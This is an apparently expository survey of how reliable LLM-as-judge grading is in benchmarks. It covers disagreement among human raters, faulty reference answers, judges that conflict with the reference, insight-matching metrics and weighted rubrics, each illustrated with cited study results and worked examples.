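Some tasks, such as interpreting what a speaker meant, can have several defensible answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Three trained evaluators rated each of 60 interpretations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

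The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, and the reliability of the three-person average was 0.74 to 0.78. The standard formula for averaging k graders, each with reliability r, is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three graders and a reliability of 0.49, the formula gives 1.47 / 1.98 = 0.74. It treats all disagreement as error. If two graders hold different but reasonable readings, averaging their ratings gives a more stable number, but not necessarily a more correct one.

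The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often disagreed with the evaluators about how far an interpretation could go beyond the speaker's words. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model described the interviewer as astonished. The evaluators gave this interpretation an average of 4.89, but the judge gave it 2.00 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly expressed astonishment. In another case, a model turned a few vague words about being a math teacher into a description of "extensive experience as an educator". The evaluators gave it 2.22, but the judge gave it 5.00.

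The judge and the evaluators disagree on the astonishment example partly because their instructions differ. The judge's faithfulness score is supposed to penalize unsupported information, while the evaluators' average rewards nuance. This difference does not explain the 5.00 for "extensive experience", which seems to be a plain error. The evaluators were not experts in mathematics teaching, and the answers were short, so the reliability figures may not apply to experts grading long reports.

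### Grader error

A grader who misreads an answer or gets tired may grade the same answer differently the second time. As with model judges, a majority vote reduces such errors if they are independent, but doesn't eliminate them. A judge trained on the votes can still learn the right standard, because random errors don't consistently favor higher or lower grades. But if three graders are each independently right 80% of the time on a pass-or-fail question, even a perfect judge would agree with their majority only about 90% of the time, and the disagreements would be the graders' errors.

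Voting does not correct mistakes that graders share. If none of them knows that later research overturned a study, they may all pass a report that relies on it, and a judge trained on their votes may learn to do the same. Judge models can share mistakes too. In *LitReview Arena*, two judge models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those where they agreed poorly with experts.

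Averaging human grades can also make a judge look better than the graders. Suppose three people and a judge measure the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors. Any two people's grades would have an expected correlation of 0.50. The average of the three people's grades has a reliability of 0.75, so the judge's expected correlation with it is the square root of 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.61. The judge appears more accurate than the people even though its grades are exactly as noisy as each person's. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives this warning about its own comparison of judges with the average of two experts.

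*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting results for items on which people agree separately from those on which they disagree. It uses the MNLI dataset, in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Over all items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and a Claude judge, so the judge seemed to do as well as a person.

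On items where at most three of the five people agreed, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 for the judge. The judge's higher alpha isn't impressive, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, even a coin flip always matches one of them. On items where all five agreed, the judge's alpha was 0.83, which shows that it made errors on questions that people found clear. The gap doesn't show how much worse the judge is than a person, because the people's alpha on these items is 1 by definition.

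Hwang and colleagues' judge looks worse under the same check. It agreed with experts on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% agreement between experts, but on the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, it agreed with them only 62.4% of the time.

### Different weighting of qualities

Graders can notice the same strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about which matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30 on the qualities they rated, and they disagreed most on replies about suicide and self-harm.

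The psychiatrists' ratings differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Jafari and colleagues call averages of such ratings "arithmetic compromises". If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a score neither would defend. Adding more graders would make the average more stable but not settle which priority is right.

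A majority vote therefore reflects the priorities of whoever does the grading, and a judge trained on it will tend to adopt them. The votes may not even be consistent. Suppose three graders rank reports A, B and C:

- The grader who cares most about coverage prefers A, then B, then C.
- The grader who cares most about citations prefers B, then C, then A.
- The grader who cares most about readability prefers C, then A, then B.

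Three graders comparing reports A, B and C can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, and no judge that gives each report a single score can match all three results. Graders can avoid the problem by rating coverage, citations and readability separately, but the benchmark's designers must then openly choose how to weight those ratings.

### Questions with no single right verdict

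A careful grader would sometimes accept more than one verdict, and vote counts don't show when that is the case. Suppose 60 of 100 graders pass the school-breakfast answer that omits the condition on test scores, and 40 fail it. All 100 may be sure of their verdicts, or all 100 may consider either verdict reasonable, with 60 happening to choose "pass". A judge that fails the answer contradicts 60 graders in the first case and none in the second.

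Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend letting graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates the causes of a set of votes with a formula:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ describes which verdicts graders would accept after careful thought, E adds their errors, and F describes how they choose when they accept several verdicts but can report only one. O is the resulting distribution of votes. The paper proves that even without errors, the votes alone do not determine θ unless graders have an option for each combination of verdicts they might accept. For a pass-or-fail question, adding an "either" option would be enough.

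In simulations, forcing graders to pick one verdict often affected the choice of judge more than grader error did. Grader error affects the comparison for every candidate judge. Forced choices can do more damage because, when more than one verdict is acceptable, people may tend to pick one and a judge another. A judge that accepts the same verdicts as the graders can therefore still score badly against their votes.

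Guerdan and colleagues also tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected for agreeing with the single verdict each grader was forced to choose performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using all the verdicts that graders considered reasonable.

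## Reference answers and their faults

Most benchmarks store a single reference answer for each question. Token F1 compares a candidate answer only with that reference, and a judge often grades using only the reference and its own knowledge, so both scores depend on the quality of the reference.

A reference answer can be faulty in four ways, which the table illustrates with the school-breakfast question. The reference answer to that question is that breakfasts raise attendance but raise test scores only where many pupils would otherwise go hungry.

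| Fault | Example | What a grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is one of many valid answers | A candidate makes the same two points in other words | The ability to recognize a paraphrase |
| The reference omits something the question asked for | The studies also found fewer late arrivals, and only the candidate reports this | The studies |
| The reference is wrong | Test scores did not rise anywhere | The studies, and permission to overrule the reference |
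| The candidate improves on an adequate reference | The candidate adds that scores rose only in studies longer than a year | The studies, and a way to credit the addition |

A judge that recognizes paraphrases can handle the first fault. The other three are harder to handle because the reference doesn't contain the information needed to detect them. If an answer that matches the reference gets full marks, a better answer can't score higher, and a longer one usually scores lower on token F1.

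### Human ratings of answer pairs

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, studied answers to SQuAD questions that did not match a reference exactly. Raters saw the question, source passage, reference and candidate, and first decided whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If not, they decided whether it could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it couldn't, they recorded separately whether it removed important information and whether it added bad information.

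Raters counted a candidate as equivalent if it could replace the reference, even if it was better. They found 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. Two raters of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so the 55% figure does not depend much on who did the rating.

The ratings do not support reading token F1 as a scale of correctness, on which an answer scoring 0.6 is twice as good as one scoring 0.3. Every band of F1 above 0 contained a sizeable share of equivalent answers, and some answers above 0.6 had a different meaning from the reference. For example, one question asked what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP". The candidate "P is not equal to NP" is about a different pair of classes, but five of its six words match the reference, and Bulian and colleagues report an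 F1 of 0.84 for it (the formula gives 0.83). In another case, the equivalent answer "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against the reference "50–140 cm".

With a tuned cutoff, F1 still agreed with the human ratings on 83% of test pairs, compared with 90% for a small model that the researchers trained on such ratings. Much of F1's agreement probably comes from candidates that share no words with the reference, since most of the completely different answers were in that group.

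F1 is also symmetric, so 2m / (c + r) stays the same if the candidate and the reference trade places. Asked what is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days, one system answered "rain" where the reference was "infrequent rain". It left out the important word and scored 0.67. An answer of "infrequent rain" to a reference of "rain" would add the important word and also score 0.67. In another case, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as a cause of acquired immunodeficiency. The reference was only "HIV/AIDS", so the SQuAD formula gives this fuller answer about 0.29.

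More references brought F1 closer to the human ratings. Luke, one of the best SQuAD systems at the time, scored 87.3 against one reference and 95.0 against all available references (three on average). Its accuracy in the human ratings was 96.8. Two other systems also gained about 7.5 points. The script keeps the best match, so adding references can never lower the score, and a rise alone would not show that the score had become more accurate.

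### Correct answers that benchmarks reject

A narrow set of references can exclude many acceptable answers. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) audited six current benchmarks of short questions about images, which use exact match or slightly looser string rules instead of token F1. On a question about which airline a photographed jet belonged to, a model answered "Air France" and got no credit because the reference was "Airfrance".

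In one study, DeepSeek-Chat, a text-only judge, reviewed more than 37,000 answers that the official scorers had rejected. People checked 570 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of the rejected answers from four open models, which raised their scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, it accepted at most 4% of those models' rejected answers.

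The corrections barely changed the ranking of the open models, with one pair of neighbors swapping places on each of two benchmarks. But they did change the gaps between models. On ST-VQA, the size of the correction varied by up to 3.3 points from model to model, while the closest two models were only 1.4 points apart.

The audit covered only rejected answers, so it could only raise scores. The judge had the reference but not the image, so it could recognize different wording but was unlikely to detect a wrong or incomplete reference.

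*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* comes closer to measuring wrong and incomplete references because its annotators looked up the facts themselves. They checked answers to factual questions, which had already been labeled correct or wrong by comparison with references. About 30% of the answers labeled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. Judges that saw only the references repeated many of these errors. They gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 to 26 correct answers that the references had excluded, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

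Graders can also be too strict when the reference is sound. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers and a judge guided by the official answers accepted 62.1%. In almost all the disagreements, only the people accepted the answer. Some of these answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific, and whether they deserve full marks is debatable.

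### Judges that disagree with the reference

A reference may contradict a judge's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created this conflict deliberately by replacing the correct references for questions from four sets with wrong ones. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. For each question, one candidate sentence gave the original answer and another gave the replacement. Thirteen models then judged both candidates against both references.

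The judges had instructions to grade against the reference, so Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it follows the reference, even when the reference is false. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with the reference "Shere Khan" replaced by "Bing Russell". GPT-4o rejected a candidate answer that named Bing Russell, on the grounds that the reference was incorrect.

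The table shows how four judges treated answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset when the reference was wrong. The "false answer" is the candidate answer that matched the wrong reference.

| Judge | Random replacement: false answer accepted | Random replacement: true answer accepted | Plausible replacement: false answer accepted | Plausible replacement: true answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
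| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 94.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, so it rejected more than 90% of the true answers. With random replacements, GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers and most of the false ones. It seems to have rejected the false answers because it knew they were wrong, and the true ones because they didn't match the reference. With plausible replacements, which are probably more like the mistakes in real answer keys, all four judges accepted more false answers than true ones, so a judge's own knowledge is a poor safeguard against a faulty key.

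Several results suggest that the judges' knowledge causes the conflict. When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, the judge graded about as accurately as with the original reference. The conflict reduced accuracy more when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and less when the question concerned fast-changing facts.

Changes to the prompt helped only partly. On SciQ with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

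Whether a judge should follow the reference depends on the benchmark. If a question is about a private document or a recent event, the judge's own knowledge may be missing or out of date, so it is right to follow the reference, as GPT-5 did. If the answer key contains errors, as it does in the conversation-memory benchmark LoCoMo, a judge that follows it reproduces those errors in its grades. The study used single-sentence factual answers, so it doesn't show how judges handle a reference that is only partly wrong, which is probably more common in synthesis.

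### When a reference helps a judge

Removing the reference altogether can make a judge much worse. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,258 writing tasks from professional texts such as essays, reports and fiction. It calls these tasks "text synthesis", but they involve composing and revising text, not drawing conclusions from evidence. For 200 tasks, 36 people with backgrounds in writing rated the outputs of nine models. The researchers then paired the outputs and checked whether the judge preferred the same one as the human raters.

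The judge agreed with people 92% of the time when the task was to write a whole text from a short instruction. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference. On the other three tasks, removing the reference also lowered agreement the most, though the drop was smaller when a model only had to fill a gap in an existing text (from 88% to 72%).

These references may have been unusually helpful. Feng and colleagues derived the instructions from the professional texts, so each reference fits its task closely. They also compared the human texts blind with answers from three models, and replaced the human text in the 10.5% of cases where a model's answer was better. References may also help less with other kinds of judgment, since a reference barely helped the judges that Chen and colleagues asked to compare the insight of clinical reviews.

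Judges without a reference also tend to grade generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that their scores cluster near the top of the scale because most answers look strong in isolation.

A judge can find errors more accurately with a source document than with a reference answer, and giving it both can make it less accurate than giving it the source alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries and in answers to questions with one correct answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flagged and the share of sound items it did not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

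| Evidence shown to the judge | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

Given only the news article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in the summaries. Adding a correct reference summary raised that to 70%. A summary can correctly include a fact that the reference leaves out, and the judge apparently treated such facts as errors. Single-answer questions don't have this problem, because an answer that differs in substance from the reference is wrong.

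The *RAVEL* judge compared overall quality, and a good reference text is a useful standard for that. The judge in Kumar and colleagues' test checked for false statements, and a statement's absence from one summary is poor evidence that it is false. A synthesis answer needs both kinds of grading. It may be sensible to do them separately, using the reference to grade quality and coverage and the sources to check facts, but neither study tested this. The finding about summaries also comes from one judge and one set of articles.

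### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to store more references. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, lets a question have several acceptable answers or require a given number of items from a list, and shows the judge which rule applies. This works well when someone can foresee the alternatives. Ye and colleagues expanded the accepted forms of their references automatically and also tidied the models' answers. Together these changes recovered only 17% of the answers that had been marked wrong but that their judge considered acceptable, and those answers were short. Paragraphs would be harder to cover, and extra references also raise the token F1 of irrelevant answers, as in *RECOM*.

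Giving the judge the source documents addresses more of the faults, because the judge can then check an addition or find that the reference is wrong. Long documents are an obstacle, however. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on summaries of long documents, providing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Selecting the relevant passages may help. In another of their tests, the judge received only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as with the full text, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Selection is likely to be harder when a conclusion rests on evidence scattered across many studies.

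If a benchmark has no source documents, a grader can retrieve evidence. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it also contains a material error. Otherwise, it consults Wikipedia passages, searching with only the question so that a wrong answer cannot influence the search. Its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that saw only the references, but it cost about four times as much. On answers that the original labels marked correct, the reference-only judge had a lower error (0.192 against 0.244). Retrieval therefore helps most when the references are incomplete. The test covered only short factual answers.

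People can also review disputed items, if the benchmark has a way to find them. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found missing answers when many models gave the same valid synonym. Another useful check is to submit the reference itself as a candidate. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, anchors the judges' scale by submitting the reference, a reference for a different case, and a restatement of the facts. If a judge gives the reference a low grade, either the judge or the reference probably has a fault.

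Reviewing only rejected answers would bias the scores upward, and reviewing only one system's answers would favor that system. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* uses a better procedure, in which annotators labeled all 167 answers where the new grader and the reference-based judges disagreed. They also labeled a random 233 of the other 831, which matters because graders can agree on a mistake. The researchers then weighted the results to represent the full set.

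The last remedy is to tell the judge to credit correct details that the reference lacks. Current prompts differ on this. The judge prompt used by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues requires the final answer to be equivalent to the reference and forbids outside knowledge. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra details that do not change or contradict the answer. *Cortex* (2026) gives its judge worked examples. If the reference names Malia and Sasha as Barack Obama's children, an answer that reverses their order passes, but one that omits Sasha or adds "Susan" fails.

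A rule against contradicting the reference is not enough for longer answers, because an invented detail may not contradict anything in it. Bulian and colleagues found that their trained grader generally accepted more specific answers, even though the extra detail could be false. A judge should credit an addition only after checking it against a source. Benchmark designers could adapt Bulian and colleagues' separate questions about removed and added information by also asking whether the sources support each addition. They would still have to decide how much credit to give a supported addition, and whether it can make up for an omission. Replacing the reference with a list of criteria makes these decisions explicit, but the list can also have gaps and errors.

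## Scoring by lists of points, insights and rubrics

The reference answer about school breakfasts makes more than one point, and a benchmark can store those points separately instead of as one sentence. The grader then looks for one point at a time, which should be easier than comparing two long texts. An answer that makes half the points can get about half the marks. Data-analysis benchmarks tend to store a list of findings and match it with the system's list. Benchmarks of research reports and professional advice more often store weighted criteria.

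### Matching insights

InsightBench gives a system a business table and a goal, and the system has to return a list of insights, such as which employee is submitting more and more support tickets. The benchmark has 100 tables and 475 reference insights. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, describe its scoring method and build a revised version. For each reference insight, the scorer finds the most similar insight in the system's list, then averages these best matches:

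insight recall = average, over the reference insights, of the best match in the system's list

The similarity between two insights can be an overlap score such as ROUGE-1 or a grade from a model judge.

With recall alone, guessing is free. A bad guess never replaces a better match, so a system could submit 200 insights and keep the benefit of every lucky one. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a score in the other direction and take the harmonic mean of the two, which they call insight F1:

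insight precision = average, over the system's insights, of the best match in the reference list

Suppose the reference list for the breakfast question has three insights: attendance rises, fewer pupils arrive late, and test scores rise only where many pupils would otherwise go hungry. A system reports that attendance rises, which is a perfect match (1.0), and that test scores rise, which is a half match (0.5). It reports nothing about late arrivals. The table shows what happens if the system adds one more insight.

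| Added insight | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| An irrelevant guess (best match 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scores rose only in studies longer than a year: true, but not on the list (best match 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| "Attendance rises" again, in other words (best match 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Precision penalizes irrelevant guesses, but it also penalizes true findings that the reference list lacks. It rewards repetition because several of a system's insights can match the same reference insight. Allowing each reference insight to match only once would fix this. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some high-scoring insights may be duplicates. They had every system submit 12 insights against a reference list of ten, so no system could gain by submitting more than the others.

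Duplicates in the reference list also distort the score. For one InsightBench table, Zhu and colleagues found two versions of the reference insight that most hardware problems involved printers. Whether a system noticed this would therefore count twice.

Matches can be loose. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an insight about IT managers who supervise too many people counts as a match for a reference insight about having too many IT managers. As summarized here, the two insights describe different problems, although their full wording may be closer.

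Zhu and colleagues have three models review each unmatched insight, to credit valid ones that are missing from the list. An insight counts if at least two models accept it. The resulting "novelty" score is the share of all the system's insights that either matched the list or passed this review. The name is misleading, since a system that reported only listed insights could score 100%. The increase over the matched share is more informative, and the largest relative increase for any system was 13.3%. The reviewing models received the goal, the table's schema and earlier insights. If they did not also see the data, they could judge only whether an insight was plausible.

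The evidence that insight F1 is better than recall is weak. Ten experts scored the results for 30 tables, and F1 was closer to their scores than recall was. But F1 was higher than recall for every system, so it would be closer to any human scores that were higher than both. It would be more useful to check which metric ranks the systems more like the experts do.

The quality of the list matters more than the choice of formula. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) uses InsightBench's scoring method but takes its reference insights from official reports on six government datasets. If a report listed its findings as bullet points, each bullet became a reference insight. Otherwise, Google's NotebookLM proposed ten insights from the text and the researchers checked them by hand. Specialists wrote the reports, which is an advantage, but they chose findings to suit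 their readers, and a large table can support many other findings. Hasegawa and colleagues note that people rarely agree on what counts as a meaningful finding. Zhu and colleagues describe their lists as representative, not exhaustive.

Questions that leave room for several analyses add to the problem. In *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) used a model to classify the questions in benchmarks about tables. In all but two benchmarks, most questions had more than one reasonable interpretation, yet most of the benchmarks check results against a single reference. Gomm and colleagues argue that a benchmark that accepts only one answer must specify its questions fully, and that one with open questions must accept several valid analyses.

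### Weighted rubrics

A rubric can cover qualities that a list of findings leaves out, such as clear writing or properly cited sources. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge decides whether the answer meets it. The score is then:

rubric score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

A small rubric for the breakfast question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
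|---|---|
| States that test scores rise only where many pupils would otherwise go hungry | 3 |
| States that attendance rises | 2 |
| Names the studies behind its claims | 1 |

An answer scores (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67 if it gives the condition on test scores and names the studies but omits attendance. The score falls to 1 / 6 = 0.17 if the judge overlooks the condition, but only to 3 / 6 = 0.50 if the judge overlooks the named studies instead.

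Longer rubrics are less sensitive to a single grading error. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 research prompts, or about 26 per prompt. If the criteria had equal weights, one wrong verdict would change the score by about 0.04. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but consistent errors don't, so a judge that is too lenient on most criteria will inflate the score however long the rubric is.

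Answers with different faults can also get the same total. In the breakfast rubric, an answer that gives only the condition on test scores gets 0.50, and so does one that gets everything right except that condition. Sharma and colleagues therefore label the criteria with the largest weights as mandatory. They warn that an answer with an overall score of 60% might have serious gaps in the essentials or might be sound but lack polish.

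Many rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, which subtract marks for errors. The same answer, judged the same way, can score differently depending on whether the rubric's author writes a check as a negative or a positive criterion. Suppose the breakfast rubric gains a criterion with weight −2, "Claims that breakfasts raise test scores everywhere". An answer that scored 0.67 before and doesn't make this claim still scores 0.67. If the author instead writes the check as a positive criterion with weight 2, "Does not claim that breakfasts raise test scores everywhere", the answer scores (3 + 1 + 2) / 8 = 0.75.

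*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that removes this difference by measuring where an answer's total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals. The formula gives 0.75 with either wording. The paper uses it to compare categories of criteria, but uses the ordinary formula for its main results.

Papers also differ in how they handle negative totals. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, set any negative answer score to 0. Akyürek and colleagues, in *PRBench*, average over all the answers first and set only a negative average to 0. If a system's two answers score −0.2 and 0.6, its average is 0.30 under the Autorubric rule and 0.20 under the PRBench rule. A paper that reports a rubric score without the formula omits a choice that can change the score by as much as the difference between two systems.

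### How the wording of criteria affects judges

Sharma and colleagues tested several ways of writing and grading criteria. Nine people and three judge models graded the same 303 reports from three commercial research systems. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

Macro F1 between the judges and human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts, satisfied or not satisfied, and 0.53 to 0.57 with a third, partially satisfied. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones. Some of the drop is expected, however, because random grading would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. On a scale where random grading is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the averages would be about 0.46 and 0.32, so two verdicts still do better, but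 by a smaller margin.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem with graded scales when they tested a judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. On four criteria with ordered levels, the judge matched the reference label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Splitting a broad criterion into several yes-or-no ones may be a better way to give partial credit. The breakfast rubric does this by checking attendance and test scores separately.

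Adding a few examples in parentheses to a criterion, such as the names of suitable studies or policies, raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points when the judge chose between two verdicts and by 3 to 4 points when it chose among three. In a separate test by Rao and Callison-Burch on students' chemistry answers, showing the judge five graded answers raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%.

Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered macro F1 by 19 to 22 points when there were two possible verdicts, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to random grading. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If the human graders used the original wording, the judges were effectively applying different criteria.

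Dev and colleagues also found that more elaborate methods often made grading worse. Their simplest judge received the whole rubric in one prompt and returned one grade. They compared it with judges that used a rubric rewritten by a model, checked each rubric item in a separate call, or used a machine-made hierarchy of smaller criteria with fitted weights. They also tried automatic prompt optimization. The table gives the average distance from expert grades as a share of the grading scale, so lower is better.

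| Judge | Biology answers, whole rubric | Biology answers, item by item | Student essays, whole rubric | Student essays, split into smaller criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.136 | 0.180 |

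On the biology answers, checking items one at a time helped the three smaller models, especially Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On records of a biology agent's work, checking items one at a time raised the error of all five judges. A rubric rewritten by a model made little difference on the essays, but it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436 on a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests.

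The study supports the conclusion that criteria a model has rewritten or subdivided need testing before anyone relies on them, which fits the ResearchRubrics result. It doesn't show that checklists are a bad idea. The essay graders had given each essay a single overall grade, so a judge that added up smaller criteria was imitating a decision that people had made differently. The biology rubrics were already expert-written lists, and the simple judge used them too. None of the tasks was research synthesis, and the judge models are now old.

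### Agreement on single criteria

Akyürek and colleagues tried to make PRBench's criteria easy to grade. The benchmark has 1,100 questions in law and finance and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. Each criterion was supposed to check one thing, contain all the information needed for grading, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. To test the judges, the researchers had two experts and several models grade two systems' answers to 101 questions.

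*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on more than 3,400 verdicts from ProfBench, another benchmark with criteria written by professionals. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judge models with each other on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria weighted from 1 to 3.

| Criteria | Graders compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
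| PRBench | One expert and another | 0.589 |
| PRBench | GPT-4.1 and the experts | 0.605 |
| PRBench | o4-mini and the experts | 0.603 |
| PRBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts | 0.535 |
| ProfBench | GPT-5 mini and experts | 0.581 |
| ProfBench, 367 verdicts | GPT-5 mini and experts | 0.455 |
| ProfBench, same 367 verdicts | Non-experts and experts | 0.281 |
| ResearcherBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.53 |

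On PRBench, the better judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can take over checking criteria, at least in law and finance. But a kappa of 0.59 means that the two experts disagreed about 40% as often as chance would predict, even on criteria meant to be objective. Experts therefore still disagree a good deal when an answer is divided into small checks.

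In ProfBench, people without expertise agreed with the experts much less often than GPT-5 mini did, which suggests that expertise matters even when a criterion is supposed to be self-contained. If non-experts check a benchmark's judge, their own mistakes might be counted as the judge's.

GPT-5 mini also gave the same verdict 97.2% of the time over eight runs, so most of its disagreements with the experts were consistent. Averaging more runs would hardly reduce them.

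On ResearcherBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that required a list of items or depth of detail. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords and allowed the categories to overlap, so the figures for each category are approximate. The pattern is still a concern for grading synthesis, because critical analysis is much of what separates a good synthesis from a list of facts.

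Both judges ranked Google's research system first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third. Claude gave the first two 0.692 and 0.620, and Gemini gave them 0.810 and 0.771. The gap between Google's and OpenAI's systems was statistically significant with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini (p = 0.219). Changing the judge altered the OpenAI system's score by 0.15, about twice the larger of the two gaps between the systems. Earlier scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the benchmark's creators had used, put OpenAI's system slightly ahead, at 0.703 to 0.693.

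### Whether the criteria cover a good answer

These agreement figures cover only the criteria on the list. Two graders could agree perfectly on every criterion of the breakfast rubric, for a kappa of 1, and still give no credit for noticing the effect of study length. They would also give full marks to an answer that included all three points but ended with a foolish conclusion based on them.

The usual reply is that experts wrote the criteria and other experts revised them. For each prompt in ResearchRubrics, one person wrote the criteria, a second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. PRBench's instructions required each rubric to cover every aspect of a perfect response, and a second professional reviewed and edited each one. This process should catch many omissions and is clearly better than an unchecked list from a model.

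There are reasons not to rely on it completely. The experts in ResearchRubrics chose topics they knew, but "expert" there means someone with a strong technical background and skill at designing tasks, not a specialist in the subject of each prompt. About half of the failures that Sharma and colleagues recorded involved synthesis or implicit requirements, which are points that a well-informed reader would expect but the prompt doesn't mention. Deciding what such a reader would expect takes knowledge that a specialist has and a generalist may lack.

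The final check on PRBench also covered only the criteria already on the list. Independent experts marked each one "agree" or "disagree" according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed with 93.9%. This is evidence that the listed criteria belong there, but a rubric missing half of its important criteria could get the same result.

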